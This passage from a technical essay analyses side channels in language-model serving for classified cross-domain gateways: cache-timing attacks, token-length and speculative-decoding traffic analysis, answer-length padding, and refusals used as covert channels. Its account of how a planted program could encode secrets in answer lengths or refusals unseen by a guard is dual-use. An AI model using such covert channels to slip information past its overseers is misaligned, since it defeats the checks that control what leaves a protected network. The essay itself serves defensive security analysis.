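To prove it, Sun and Xiao replace the text in the other accounts' requests with fresh text, one account at a time. Each replacement changes what the customer sees by at most ε, so k replacements change it by at most k × ε. If ε is zero, the customer learns nothing about what other accounts have written, however the provider schedules its work.

So when Low and High users share an engine, High's reading can't speed up Low's answers unless Low can learn something about what High has read. If three High users have sent a certain text, ε is 0.001, and no wait exceeds 60 seconds, Low's average wait can fall by at most 0.18 seconds.

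Little is lost if Low cannot reuse what the engine has stored for High, since there is no particular reason why Low should benefit from High's work. On a shared engine, letting High reuse what is stored for Low also leaks, even though information is allowed to flow from Low to High. When High's request matches text stored for Low, every Low request queued behind it speeds up, and Low may learn that High has used the text. To prevent this, High would need its own engine with a copy of Low's cache.

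Accounts can share a cache without leakage. Sun and Xiao describe an engine that runs in step with a simulated copy of its own scheduler. The copy treats every hit on another account's text as a miss and calculates when each step would have ended. The real engine skips the cached work, waits, and releases each answer at the time set by the copy, so every customer sees what it would have seen without sharing. Their proof assumes a single engine, exact release times, and answers that don't depend on which other requests the engine is processing. The version of vLLM they tested doesn't meet the last condition. Physical effects can also make the scheme fail, because a processor that has been idle runs its next steps slightly faster.

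The time saved then becomes idle processor time, which only the provider can use, for example to save electricity. The provider also can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a small margin to every step that might contain a hit. Sun and Xiao estimate that on an engine with a constant backlog of prompts, these margins use up the 68 milliseconds saved by a 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, and then keep accumulating. They recommend that providers who need isolation give each trust domain its own cache instead.

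### What *Mirage* proves

*Mirage* claims a provable defence that keeps the shared cache. It assumes an attacker who knows the beginning of a private prompt and tries one continuation after another to recover the rest. A gateway in front of the engine therefore counts the different continuations it has seen of each opening. By default, the first passes without delay. If a second follows soon after, the gateway delays the first token of every answer to a prompt with that opening until it is at least as late as in about 97% of genuine cache misses.

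In the tests, one published attack recovered 92.4% of its targets from an unprotected 14-billion-parameter model and 0.2% from a protected one. On a smaller model, an ordinary first visitor still got a first token in 150 milliseconds, compared with 418 milliseconds during an attack.

The central proof covers a single probe sent after the delays have begun. It sets an upper limit on the advantage any test can gain from the timing of that probe's own response, from the first token to the last. The limit depends on how closely delayed hits resemble misses, and the remaining difference was about 0.06 in the experiments.

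Sun and Xiao's attack falls within the threat model of *Mirage*, where the attacker's powers include using several accounts, sending carefully timed batches of requests and seeing the full timing of every response. The listeners are simply more of the attacker's own requests. But the guarantee in *Mirage* covers only the response to the probe. The listeners need not share the probe's opening, so nothing would cause the gateway to delay them. The saving reaches them because the engine keeps serving other requests at full speed, which *Mirage* presents as an advantage of its design. One probe can also be enough for Sun and Xiao, and by default the first probe isn't delayed at all.

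*Mirage* aims to stop attackers from reconstructing long secrets, and doesn't claim to hide everything the first probe reveals. One yes-or-no result contributes little to reconstructing a long secret, but for Low, a single yes or no may be the whole secret.

Sun and Xiao did not test *Mirage* itself. They evaluated a perfect version of hiding the hit, which is at least as strong as delaying the probe, so their attack should still work on engines that take requests in order of arrival. The tests in *Mirage* used an engine that first serves the request with the longest cached opening, which Sun and Xiao's proof doesn't cover. A provider could also have the gateway count every request on a private service, which would probably delay many of the listeners too. This might weaken the attack, but the guarantee would still not cover it.

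### Separate caches and separate engines

If each domain has its own cache, Low can no longer get cache hits on text that High has stored. vLLM supports this with a salt, a value that becomes part of each cache entry's key, so requests with different salts never match. Separate caches mean that some work is repeated. In *Mirage*'s experiments, separating customers' caches raised the median time to first token by about 45% on the 14-billion-parameter model. An office that asks 200 questions a day could easily tolerate that delay.

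Cache separation has to hold at every layer between the user and the engine. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested three commercial providers directly and found no cache sharing between accounts. Fahey then repeated the tests through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' requests under its own account, and found sharing between customers at all three providers. Response delays revealed the sharing at one provider. The other two reported how many tokens had come from the cache, so an attacker would not have needed to measure delays, although at one of these only about one request in twenty was affected. A cross-domain gateway that sent High and Low questions to the model under one account could have the same fault.

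Two domains with separate caches on one engine still share a queue, so High's long prompts still delay Low's questions. They also share memory, so heavy use by High may push out Low's stored text. Separate engines remove both problems. In the query arrangement, though, Low's questions need a model that can read High files, so an engine on the Low network can't answer them. The closest option is an engine on the High network that handles only Low's questions, so they don't queue with High analysts' requests.

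But the search, the prompt, the hidden reasoning and the review still depend on High files, so even a cache that serves only Low's questions can reveal a change in those files. Suppose the office asks about the harbour at nine o'clock and again at ten past. If the software fetches the same reports both times, the engine reuses its stored results and the second answer comes quickly. If a new report has arrived and comes first in the prompt, the stored results no longer match and the engine has to process everything again. For 10,000 tokens of reports, that would add about 1.4 seconds at the speeds Alikhani and colleagues measured. Low could then suspect that High's file on the harbour had changed in the last ten minutes.

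The engine can avoid this if, after each Low question, it discards everything it has stored from High documents. Reprocessing 10,000 tokens for each of 200 questions a day would take less than five minutes in total. The software can also give every prompt the same number of tokens.

Hidden reasoning is harder to equalise. Capping its length doesn't help much, because a model that finds nothing of interest will stop well short of the cap. To hide the difference, the engine would have to wait as long as reasoning up to the cap would have taken. With a cap of 1,000 tokens at 0.074 seconds each, every answer, even a bare yes, would take at least 74 seconds.

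## Rhythm and packet size of a streamed answer

When a service streams an answer, each token or small group of tokens travels in its own packet, and a network eavesdropper can record each packet's timing and size in bytes. A 200-token answer can therefore reveal 200 sizes and 199 inter-token gaps when streamed, compared with one size and one arrival time when sent whole.

Encryption does not hide the size or timing of packets. TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, makes the text unreadable but adds only a fixed number of bytes, so longer text still makes a longer packet. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from its own service, an answer about Portugal in which the token "Port" travelled in a packet of length 95 and "ug" in one of length 93. Anyone who knows that 91 of that length is overhead can subtract it to find how many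 letters each token has.

### From token lengths to text

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, tested whether token lengths are enough to recover what an assistant wrote. Many sentences fit the same lengths. If an eavesdropper knows only that one noun has four letters and another has five, nearly 800,000 pairs are possible. To narrow the choice, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model on about 550,000 GPT-4 answers to translate sequences of lengths into sentences. This was easier because assistants tend to open their answers with stock phrases.

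On 10,000 test answers, the attack closely reconstructed the opening sentence 29% of the time and got its topic right 55% of the time. Over whole answers, it got the topic right 38% of the time and closely reconstructed about 5%, though the opening-sentence figures are often quoted for whole answers. The test for topic was generous. It counted a reconstruction about alcohol and sleep patterns as a success when the original sentence was about alcohol and liver function. An eavesdropper reading that reconstruction would learn that someone was asking about alcohol but would be misled about why.

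Weiss and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on live traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Cloudflare reproduced their examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that an eavesdropper cannot check a guess, and so cannot tell a fluent wrong sentence from a right one. Cloudflare then began adding a random-length string to every streamed piece to hide the length of the token inside.

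### Drafting ahead

Padding of this kind doesn't change the timing, which can depend on the text because of speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects, and the small model starts drafting again from there.

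The sizes of the bursts show how predictable each stretch of the answer was. When the answer is a list of the numbers from one to fifty, the small model nearly always predicts the next tokens correctly, and they arrive in bursts of about five. With fifty random numbers, its predictions are usually wrong, and the tokens arrive one or two at a time.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), Carlini and Nasr found signs of this kind of shortcut in commercial services. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard questions at the same speed, but the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on the easy ones. Carlini and Nasr couldn't tell which technique OpenAI was using, but they didn't need this information for their attack.

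In laboratory tests on open-source systems, researchers could tell conversations about medicine from conversations about programming with 90% to nearly 100% accuracy after several exchanges. On the live ChatGPT website, using packet sizes as well as timing, they reached about 80% from a single answer, where guessing would get 50%. They also identified the language of an answer from ten possibilities about half the time. These attacks did not recover any text. A separate attack recovered details such as phone numbers from open-source systems, but the attacker had to make the victim's software send repeated requests containing text the attacker had chosen.

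Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which happened to blur the timing enough that Carlini and Nasr could tell two prompts apart only 60% of the time. Once they corrected for the number of tokens in each packet, which they could infer from its size, they were right every time.

Speculative decoding can also expose stored documents. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* tested four versions of the technique, according to its abstract, which is reproduced in the February 2026 Schneier on Security post *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*. An eavesdropper could use the pattern of accepted and rejected drafts to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy ranged from 78% to 100% when the model's word choices were fairly predictable and from 24% to nearly 100% when they were more random, compared with 2% for guessing. The attack could also extract confidential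 text from a store used for drafting, at more than 25 tokens a second. A classified system that drew its drafts from High documents would run a serious risk of leaking them.

### One topic among 10,000 conversations

Telling two topics apart is much easier than finding one rare topic in ordinary traffic. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried the harder task on 28 commercial models. They wrote 100 versions of a target question, whether money laundering is legal, and put each to every model 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes and times of the encrypted packets and trained classifiers to pick out the target, holding back a fifth of the versions for testing.

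Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of the topic's conversations that get flagged. McDonald and Bar Or combined them into a score on which guessing would get about 50%. Twelve of the 28 models scored above 98% in their results table, although the text says 17. For most models, packet sizes alone were enough to detect the topic.

They then estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 20% recall, meaning the eavesdropper would catch one in five of the target conversations with no false alarms.

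That 100% precision figure is less certain than it looks. For four of the models, precision drops from 100% to exactly 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary conversations would produce 10.5%, so 100% appears to mean that a test of about that size had no false alarms. An attack that wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 1,000 would still have about a one in ten chance of raising no false alarms in such a test. It would raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 conversations containing one target. Microsoft, where McDonald and Bar Or work, cautions in its own account that the precision figures are projections limited by the volume and variety of the data.

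McDonald and Bar Or collected traffic from real commercial services, but they sent all the questions themselves. Real users would ask about the topic in more varied ways and in the middle of longer conversations. McDonald and Bar Or argue that longer conversations would help the eavesdropper, and their attack did improve with more training data. They acknowledge that mixed traffic and network noise could make the attack harder.

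### Padding, batching and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was easy to attack and hard to protect. Random padding cut the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Batching tokens in groups of five cut it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Injecting dummy packets at random intervals cut it from 98.1% to 93.3%, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Even small reductions like these matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against one undefended model, about the same as it scored against models with padding. At 10% recall, its projected precision against that undefended model was 2.3%, or more than 40 false alarms for every correct flag. At 5% recall, its precision was still 100%, though on the same small test. This helps explain how Microsoft could conclude that the attack was no longer a practical risk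 with padding, even though the score stayed above 90%.

For most of the other models tested, simulated batches of five tokens removed most of the risk. But batch size isn't a reliable guide to safety. Alibaba's Qwen services already sent more than four tokens at a time on average, and the attack still had a projected precision of 100% at 20% recall. Amazon's Nova Pro sent tokens one at a time and was one of the hardest models to attack.

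All these measurements predate the fixes. McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers in June 2025, and OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft added defences between August and October. Other providers declined or didn't reply.

### Recovering the conversation

Websites that other companies build on a provider's model may also undo the provider's defence. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how such websites stream answers to visitors in *NETECHO*. OpenAI's API usually sent GPT-4o's tokens in pairs, but common website software separated them and streamed them to the visitor one by one. An eavesdropper near the visitor could then see the length of every token.

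Zhang and colleagues first tried to identify which of ten topics an answer was about, using medical diagnoses and clauses from legal contracts. They were right 73% of the time for medicine and 81% for law with traffic straight from OpenAI's interface, and about 90% of the time for both with traffic from a website built on the same interface.

The researchers then tried to recover the conversation itself. The attacker collects thousands of sample conversations from the same service and finds those whose traffic most resembles the victim's. A language model uses these samples to generate an answer whose token lengths fit the recorded packets, and a second model predicts the question. The attacker sends these guesses to the service, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and improves the guesses over three rounds.

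The paper reports an average success rate of 95%, but it counts any recovered conversation at least 50% similar to the real one as a success. In the medical test, the attacker's starting samples were already about 57% similar to the victim's answer and 80% similar to the question, averaged over the paper's three measures of similarity. An attacker could therefore often have reached the 50% threshold by submitting someone else's conversation.

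Letter-by-letter similarity is a better test of whether the attack recovered text. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect copy, the starting samples for the legal answers scored 0.42. The attack raised the score to 0.86, close to the real wording, on the website that streamed single tokens, but only to 0.49 on OpenAI's own interface, which sent tokens in pairs. Grouping protected DeepSeek's interface less, with a score of 0.71. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at a time, so the number in each group varies with the text and gives the attacker more to match.

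The same difference shows up when padding hides the token lengths. Zhang and colleagues estimated that padding leaves an eavesdropper with only the number of tokens in each group. For GPT-4o, these counts identified the topic about 11% of the time, hardly better than guessing. For DeepSeek's interface, they still did so 73% of the time for medicine and 54% for law. A provider that pads its packets but still sends tokens in bursts may therefore have removed only part of the leak. Adding one dummy packet for every five real packets lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. DeepSeek's interface came close to full protection only when there were as many dummy packets as real ones.

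Some of the testing was more like field use than a laboratory experiment, since the OpenAI and DeepSeek services were live. But the researchers ran two of the six systems themselves, and the victims' conversations came from the same collections as the attacker's samples. Contract clauses are also formulaic, so an analyst's question about a harbour would presumably be harder to reconstruct. Zhang and colleagues did not attack the chat websites that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves, which both pad and batch. Of the seven arrangements they examined, they considered only this one fully defended.

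### Identifying the model and the task

An eavesdropper may want to know which system is answering or what kind of work it is doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models running on their own server. A classifier identified the model from the packets about 96% of the time, even for prompts absent from its training data. Burst sizes leaked about 3.0 of the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten models apart.

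The kind of prompt was harder to identify. The six kinds included summaries, computer code and mathematics, and the classifier identified the right one from the answer's traffic alone 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 76.7%.) It confused code and mathematics more often than any other pair, because both tend to produce answers in several steps with similar timing.

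Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded the traffic between a language model and teams of two to five AI agents, programs that call the model repeatedly to carry out a task. From this traffic, a classifier correctly identified which of ten kinds of task a team was working on about 86% of the time. With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 67% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. Without packet or burst sizes, the classifier was still right more than half the time, so padding alone would not hide what the agents were doing.

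The attacks in the benchmark recovered no text, and the test conditions favoured the eavesdropper. Every exchange belonged to one of a few known categories, and the agents' traffic was recorded without leaving the server, so it contained no network noise. Even so, rewording the prompts cut the accuracy of model identification from 93% to 70%.

### Streaming between High sites

A guard can't sensibly pass a live stream, because the fortieth token may turn a harmless sentence into a secret after the guard has released the first 39. It could release one sentence at a time, but it would have to judge each without seeing the next, and Low would get the size and timing of every sentence. Both approaches are hard to reconcile with the GCSB's rule that a designated person must authorise everything leaving a highly classified network.

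These attacks therefore hardly apply to the query arrangement. They matter more when an answer stays within High but travels over somebody else's network. Suppose analysts at a distant base use a High model in a data centre over an encrypted link that a telephone company carries. Both ends are High, so the answers need no guard and the service can stream them. The telephone company counts as Low, but it can see every packet.

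Remote-screen access has a similar weakness. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about untrusted Low devices, so an analyst who uses a High model through a remote desktop should also be on a High machine. The encrypted link between the two machines is then exposed again. Each new word changes the screen, so the updates may follow the rhythm of the tokens. Software that refreshes the screen at fixed intervals would blur that rhythm, much as batching does. None of the experiments above measured screen traffic, so it is unclear how much of the pattern would survive.

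An eavesdropper on such a link would have a harder job than one watching a commercial chat service. All the attacks assume that the eavesdropper can pick out the packets of a single conversation, but if the base sends everything through one encrypted tunnel, the packets of many users are mixed together. This mixing doesn't help when only one analyst is working, for example late at night.

The eavesdropper also can't send practice questions to a High model. It might train on the public version of the same model, but timing depends on how the operator runs the system. Carlini and Nasr found that the timing pattern they learned for GPT-3.5 stopped working after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed something. Token lengths should transfer better, since they depend only on the text and the model's tokenizer, and the major vendors publish their tokenizers.

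Even a poor attack could reveal a sudden change in what the analysts are asking about. Suppose the base sends 200 questions a day, or 50,000 a year, and an eavesdropper correctly flags 20% of the questions about a certain harbour but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. If analysts ask five questions about the harbour in a year, the eavesdropper gets one correct flag and about 50 false ones, which are useless together. But if the harbour becomes urgent and analysts ask 20 questions about it in one day, the eavesdropper gets about four flags that day instead of the usual one every five days.

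The simplest protection is to stop streaming, which Microsoft suggests to users of chat services who are worried about privacy. At 0.074 seconds per token, an analyst would then wait about a minute for an 800-token answer, and an eavesdropper would still see when it was sent and how long it was. Constant traffic on the link would also hide the streaming pattern.

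## Length of the answer, and padding

Even when the guard holds an answer until it is complete, encryption doesn't hide the answer's length from an eavesdropper on the line between the guard and the Low office. Padding can hide the length from the eavesdropper, but not from the Low office, the recipient, which has to remove the filler to read the answer and so learns its real length.

### Why length follows content

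An answer usually gets longer as the amount of material it draws on increases. Suppose the Low office asks for a summary of everything releasable about the harbour, and each matching High report adds a sentence of about 30 tokens. An eavesdropper can then estimate the number of reports from the size of the answer. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) expected a similar leak from a system that checks text against confidential rules and explains each violation. They did not test that case, but ran experiments on classification and translation.

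In the classification tests, a model put a text into one of two classes and then explained its choice. One task was to decide whether two arguments were similar, and Google's Gemma 2 tended to write more when they weren't. Across 12 tasks, an eavesdropper who knew the task, the length of the input and the number of tokens in the output could identify the class 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the worked examples in the prompt gave longer explanations for the class that already tended to get longer ones, the success rate rose by about 15 percentage points. With such examples, it reached 87% for OpenAI's GPT-4o on five of the tasks. One task stayed near 50% throughout, because Gemma 2's explanations were about the same length for both classes.

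Languages differ in how many bytes a token covers and in how long a translation is compared with the original. After watching 50 translations into the same unknown language, an eavesdropper could identify that language 77% to 83% of the time, choosing from 10 to 13 possibilities. With one of the three models, a single translation was enough 48% of the time. In these experiments, the eavesdropper already knew the original language. On a High network, the original language is more likely to be the secret, for example when analysts translate intercepted messages into English, and the experiments did not cover that case.

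The main results assume an exact token count, which an eavesdropper gets only from a streamed answer. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie therefore repeated the tests with streaming off, using the total response time to estimate the count. The success rate hardly changed on translation servers that handled one request at a time. GPT-4o was harder because its time per token varied more than twofold with load. They still identified the class about 75% of the time by sending their own requests to measure the current speed. A Low office can also measure a High model's speed by asking it questions.

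The kind of material in the prompt also affects length. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), a reasoning model wrote its shortest responses when the material was helpful and its longest when it was misleading, perhaps because the model tried to reconcile conflicting clues. High reports that contradict each other might also lengthen an answer, even if the number of reports stays the same.

Doubt can make a model write more too. *U-Space* (2026) found that, on four sets of questions, the median length of reasoning that led to a wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times that of reasoning that led to a right one. The lengths overlapped so much that a single long answer is weak evidence of an error. On a set of maths problems in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), choosing by length alone identified the right answer in a pair of one right and one wrong between 84% and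 93% of the time, depending on the model. Length was a weaker signal on other kinds of question in all eight models.

The link also varies between models. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% at moderate lengths to 44% among the longest tenth of its answers, while Qwen3's accuracy changed little with length. An eavesdropper would need to know which model High was using before taking a long answer as a sign of doubt.

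### Secrets that change unrelated answers

A secret given to a model may affect the length of its answers even to unrelated questions. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models a secret digit, told them to keep it private, and sent them ordinary requests from real chat users. A program trained on each model's behaviour then guessed the digit from the length of the response. It was right 69% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 54% for Claude Opus 4.6, 41% for GPT-5.4 and about 23% for GPT-5.4 nano, compared with 10% for random guessing.

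When the researchers shuffled the digits in the training data, accuracy fell to about chance, so the program was probably not just finding patterns in noise. But the test had only 80 episodes, and all ten digits appeared in training. It is also unclear why a 7 should make an unrelated answer longer than a 4 would. Fairoze and colleagues propose that models leak by avoiding the value they must protect, which explains missing digits better than it explains changes in length.

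High reports vary much more than digits do, and an attacker would have to learn how the model behaves from examples with known secrets. But if the result holds up, the Low office could learn something about a High file without asking about it, and the guard would find nothing wrong with the questions or the answers.

### Reasoning that the reader never sees

A model's visible answer is often shorter than its hidden reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), an OpenAI model assessed 22 human-rights cases. For each case, it wrote an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning, depending on the prompt, and 1,000 to 1,300 visible tokens.

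*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that hidden tokens lengthen the wait for an answer and are counted in the usage data that OpenAI and Anthropic return.

More High material doesn't always lead to more reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models solved maths problems with and without a long additional input. The input shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it, which is largely checking, by 36%. Forty pages about the harbour could therefore take the model longer to process but lead it to write less, and the two effects on response time might partly cancel out.

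A Low user can also choose questions that make the difference larger. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes a cryptographer's test of a model whose instructions contained a secret number and an order not to reveal it. For some requests, the model reasoned much longer if a particular bit of the number was 1 than if it was 0, although the visible answer was the same. Padding that answer would not have hidden the difference, which showed up in the wait, the token count, and the size of the encrypted copy of the reasoning that the service returns to the customer's software.

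The post covers 80 trials but gives no error rate, and OpenAI told the author that it could not reproduce the result. The author suggests that models could check whether a request is allowed before they reason about it, but points out that the check often requires reasoning.

### Padding to one size or a few

The most thorough defence against an eavesdropper is to pad every answer to the size of the longest, which is 800 tokens in the example office. The eavesdropper then learns nothing from the size of a message, but if the average answer is 250 tokens, traffic grows by a factor of 3.2.

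Padding answers to size classes takes less padding than making them all the same length. If the software pads each answer up to 100, 200, 400 or 800 tokens, an eavesdropper can see only four sizes, which carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per answer, or 400 bits a day at 200 answers a day.

The extra traffic depends on the mix of answer lengths. Suppose that on an ordinary day 60 answers have up to 100 tokens, 50 have 101 to 200, 50 have 201 to 400, and 40 are longer. Padding each answer to the maximum length of its class raises the day's total from about 50,000 tokens to 68,000.

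*Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2018) proposes a general rule called Padmé, which rounds lengths up in steps that widen as messages get longer. Applied to tokens, it would round lengths between 64 and 128 up to a multiple of 8, and lengths between 512 and 1,024 up to a multiple of 32. It always adds less than 12%, but it leaves 56 possible sizes between 20 and 800 tokens.

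| Padding | Possible sizes | Most bits per answer | Most bits per day | Traffic compared with no padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 781 | 9.6 | 1,922 | 1 |
| Padmé | 56 | 5.8 | 1,161 | under 1.12 |
| 100, 200, 400, 800 | 4 | 2 | 400 | 1.36 |
| 200, 800 | 2 | 1 | 200 | 1.88 |
| 800 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |

Padmé can fail completely when there are only a few possible messages. *Optimally Hiding Object Sizes with Constrained Padding* (2021) describes a small collection of files whose sizes were so far apart that Padmé padded each to a different size, and an eavesdropper could still identify every file. A classified gateway could have the same problem, since the GCSB says such gateways mostly carry highly structured formal messages. Ten standard replies of very different lengths might be padded to ten different sizes. The operator would do better to choose padded sizes that several replies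 share. *Minimizing Information Leakage under Padding Constraints* (2022) gives algorithms that choose sizes by balancing an observer's chance of guessing the message against the extra traffic.

Four size classes still let a planted program deliberately signal two bits per answer to an eavesdropper. It could pass a 256-bit key in 128 answers, which is less than a day's traffic. Without padding, it would need only 27 answers. Size classes protect better against accidental leaks. If new reports lengthen the harbour answer from 20 tokens to 60, both versions are padded to 100, and the eavesdropper sees no change. But if they lengthen it from 190 to 210, the padded message doubles in size, which the eavesdropper can see.

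Even with the single class, this office would send little data. At about four bytes per token, 200 answers of 800 tokens come to 640 kilobytes a day, less than a typical phone photo. Padding the time adds more overhead. An eavesdropper who knows when the question left can estimate the answer's length from the wait, whatever the size of the message, so the software also has to delay short answers. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimated that giving every translation the token count of the most demanding language would add a performance overhead of 93% for one model and about 13% for two others.

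The guard should supply the filler after checking the answer and before encryption. If the High software supplied random filler, a planted program could hide secrets in it, and the guard could not distinguish them from noise.

### Random amounts of filler

Random padding avoids fixed classes, but an eavesdropper can defeat it by watching repeated answers. Suppose the answer about the harbour has 150 tokens when High has no new reports and 170 when it does, and the software adds between 0 and 100 tokens at random. A total below 170 is possible only if there are no new reports, and one above 250 only if there are some. About one answer in five therefore reveals whether High has new reports, and the chance that at least one of ten answers does so is 89%. If the software padded both versions to 200 tokens instead, their length would reveal nothing, however often the office asked.

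The software could choose the padding once for each question and reuse it, so that repeating the question no longer helped an observer. But then a change of 20 tokens in the answer's length from one day to the next would be visible. For streamed packets, random padding only slightly weakened the attack that McDonald and Bar Or tested.

### Answers that don't fit

An answer of 1,000 tokens is too long for the largest class, which holds 800. If the software returns an error instead, the eavesdropper learns that the answer was unusually long. Padding the answer to an extra class of 1,600 tokens would reveal the same thing. Cutting the answer off at 800 tokens keeps the size constant, but if the Low user then asks for the rest, the eavesdropper sees a second exchange straight after the first.

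Splitting an answer into several messages can undo much of the protection that padding gives. If the software may send up to three messages and pads each one separately to one of the four classes, there are 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 possible sequences, which can carry 6.4 bits instead of 2. The software should pad the whole answer first and then cut it into equal pieces. With pieces of 100 tokens, every answer is sent as one, two, four or eight pieces, so the number of pieces can carry at most 2 bits.

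### What the recipient still sees

The limits in the table apply only to an eavesdropper who can't read the answers. A Low user who strips off the filler can still distinguish 781 possible lengths, so a planted program could pass up to 9.6 bits per answer to an accomplice in the Low office. The guard checks every word of these answers to see whether it is fit for Low, but it doesn't check whether an answer should have been 140 words long or 141.

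To limit what the recipient learns, the operator has to restrict the answers themselves. If the guard passes only "yes", "no" and "no information", each answer carries at most 1.6 bits, and the guard can inspect all of it. Such answers would be useless for many of the office's questions.

Another option is to tell the model to write to a fixed length, but *LIFEBench* (2025) found models generally unreliable at following such instructions, especially for long texts. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie asked for a 60-word explanation on three of the leakiest classification tasks. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 62% against GPT-4o but rose slightly, from 79% to 80%, against Gemma 2.

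Even if the model kept exactly to the set length, the secret could affect what it wrote. If the High files held nothing new, a model that had to write 60 words about the harbour might fill them with the harbour's history. If the files held a dozen new reports, it would have no room for history, and someone in the Low office who read the answers every morning could notice the difference. Fairoze and colleagues recovered Claude Opus 4.6's secret digit 63% of the time from a numerical summary of each sentence's meaning, more often than from length. The same method did no better than guessing against GPT-5.4, so a fixed length might protect the secret with some models but not others.

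## Refusals, errors and missing answers

The Low office sometimes gets a refusal, an error or no reply instead of an answer. Suppose it asks the High model about a programme called Heron. If the programme exists, the model replies that it can't discuss it; otherwise, it replies that it knows of no such programme. The guard lets the refusal through because it contains no secret, but Low can infer from it that Heron exists.

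Low chooses the names, so it can try as many as it likes. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports that a model may refuse only when a request contains a fragment of the secret it is protecting, so the refusal confirms the fragment.

Some refusals even state the secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes 895 attempts to get a model to reveal a protected value it had already read. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted it. A guard that knew the value could catch these refusals, but it couldn't catch the one about Heron, because every word of that refusal is fit for Low.

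### Four sources of a "no"

A "no" can come from the model's training, an access rule, the guard or a time limit.

| Source | What it can depend on | What Low sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The question, any High files in the prompt, chance | A polite refusal, worded differently each time |
| An access rule | Who is asking, the labels on matching files | An immediate denial |
| The guard's block | The words of the answer, a reviewer's judgement | Nothing, or a notice some minutes later |
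| A timeout | The amount of work, the load on the machines | An error after a fixed wait |

The model's own refusals are the hardest to predict, because they can depend on anything in the prompt. The model also doesn't reliably follow instructions about when to refuse. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was told to reveal the theme of a research symposium only to someone who gave the right pass phrase, but refused a user who gave it. Mistakes like this make a single refusal weaker evidence, but Low can compensate by asking again.

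An access rule can compare the user's clearance with the labels on files before the model reads anything. The software enforcing the rule leaks information if it reports what it has withheld, for example by telling Low that three matching files are above its clearance. If the software silently leaves those files out of the search, the model answers as though they didn't exist.

Whether the guard blocks an answer depends on the answer's content, and therefore on the High files behind it. A block can also reveal the guard's own rules. If Heron is on the list of forbidden terms, the guard will block an answer that merely repeats the name from the question, even if the model had no information about the programme.

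A timeout is a cruder version of a long wait. If the software gives up after 60 seconds and new reports about the harbour push the work past that limit, the error reveals much the same as the delay would have. (Someone who shares the processor may be able to infer a refusal from how briefly the model ran.)

A model can also avoid a secret without refusing to answer. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models were given a secret word and had to write a short story without revealing it. The word never appeared in any story. But when the instructions told the models to actively hide the word, all but one avoided it so strongly that their stories resembled it less than a random story did. One model that was hiding "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. A reader who knows that models do this can infer something about the secret from what the story avoids.

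Fairoze and colleagues trained an attacking program by trial and error. It extracted full Social Security numbers from realistic AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They concluded that training a model to keep secrets and filtering its output are not enough. This is a good reason to decide whether to refuse before the model reads the secret.

### How much refusals can carry

If each of the office's 200 daily questions ends in either an answer or a refusal, a planted program that chooses between them can send one bit per question, or 200 bits a day, enough to pass a 256-bit key by the second day. If Low can tell all four kinds of "no" apart, each question has five possible outcomes, and the limit rises to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per question, or about 464 bits a day.

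To reach 200 bits a day, the program would have to refuse about half of all questions, which somebody would notice. If the system refuses only 1% of questions, its refusals can carry at most

0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.08

bits per question, or 16 bits a day. An innocent system that refuses at random moments stays within this limit too, and if the moments have nothing to do with High files, it leaks nothing at all.

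A planted program could still exploit a 1% refusal rate by refusing two of each day's 200 questions and signalling through its choice of which two. There are 19,900 possible pairs, so each day's choice carries 14.3 bits. Sending the 256-bit key would take 18 working days, and the number of refusals would look normal each day.

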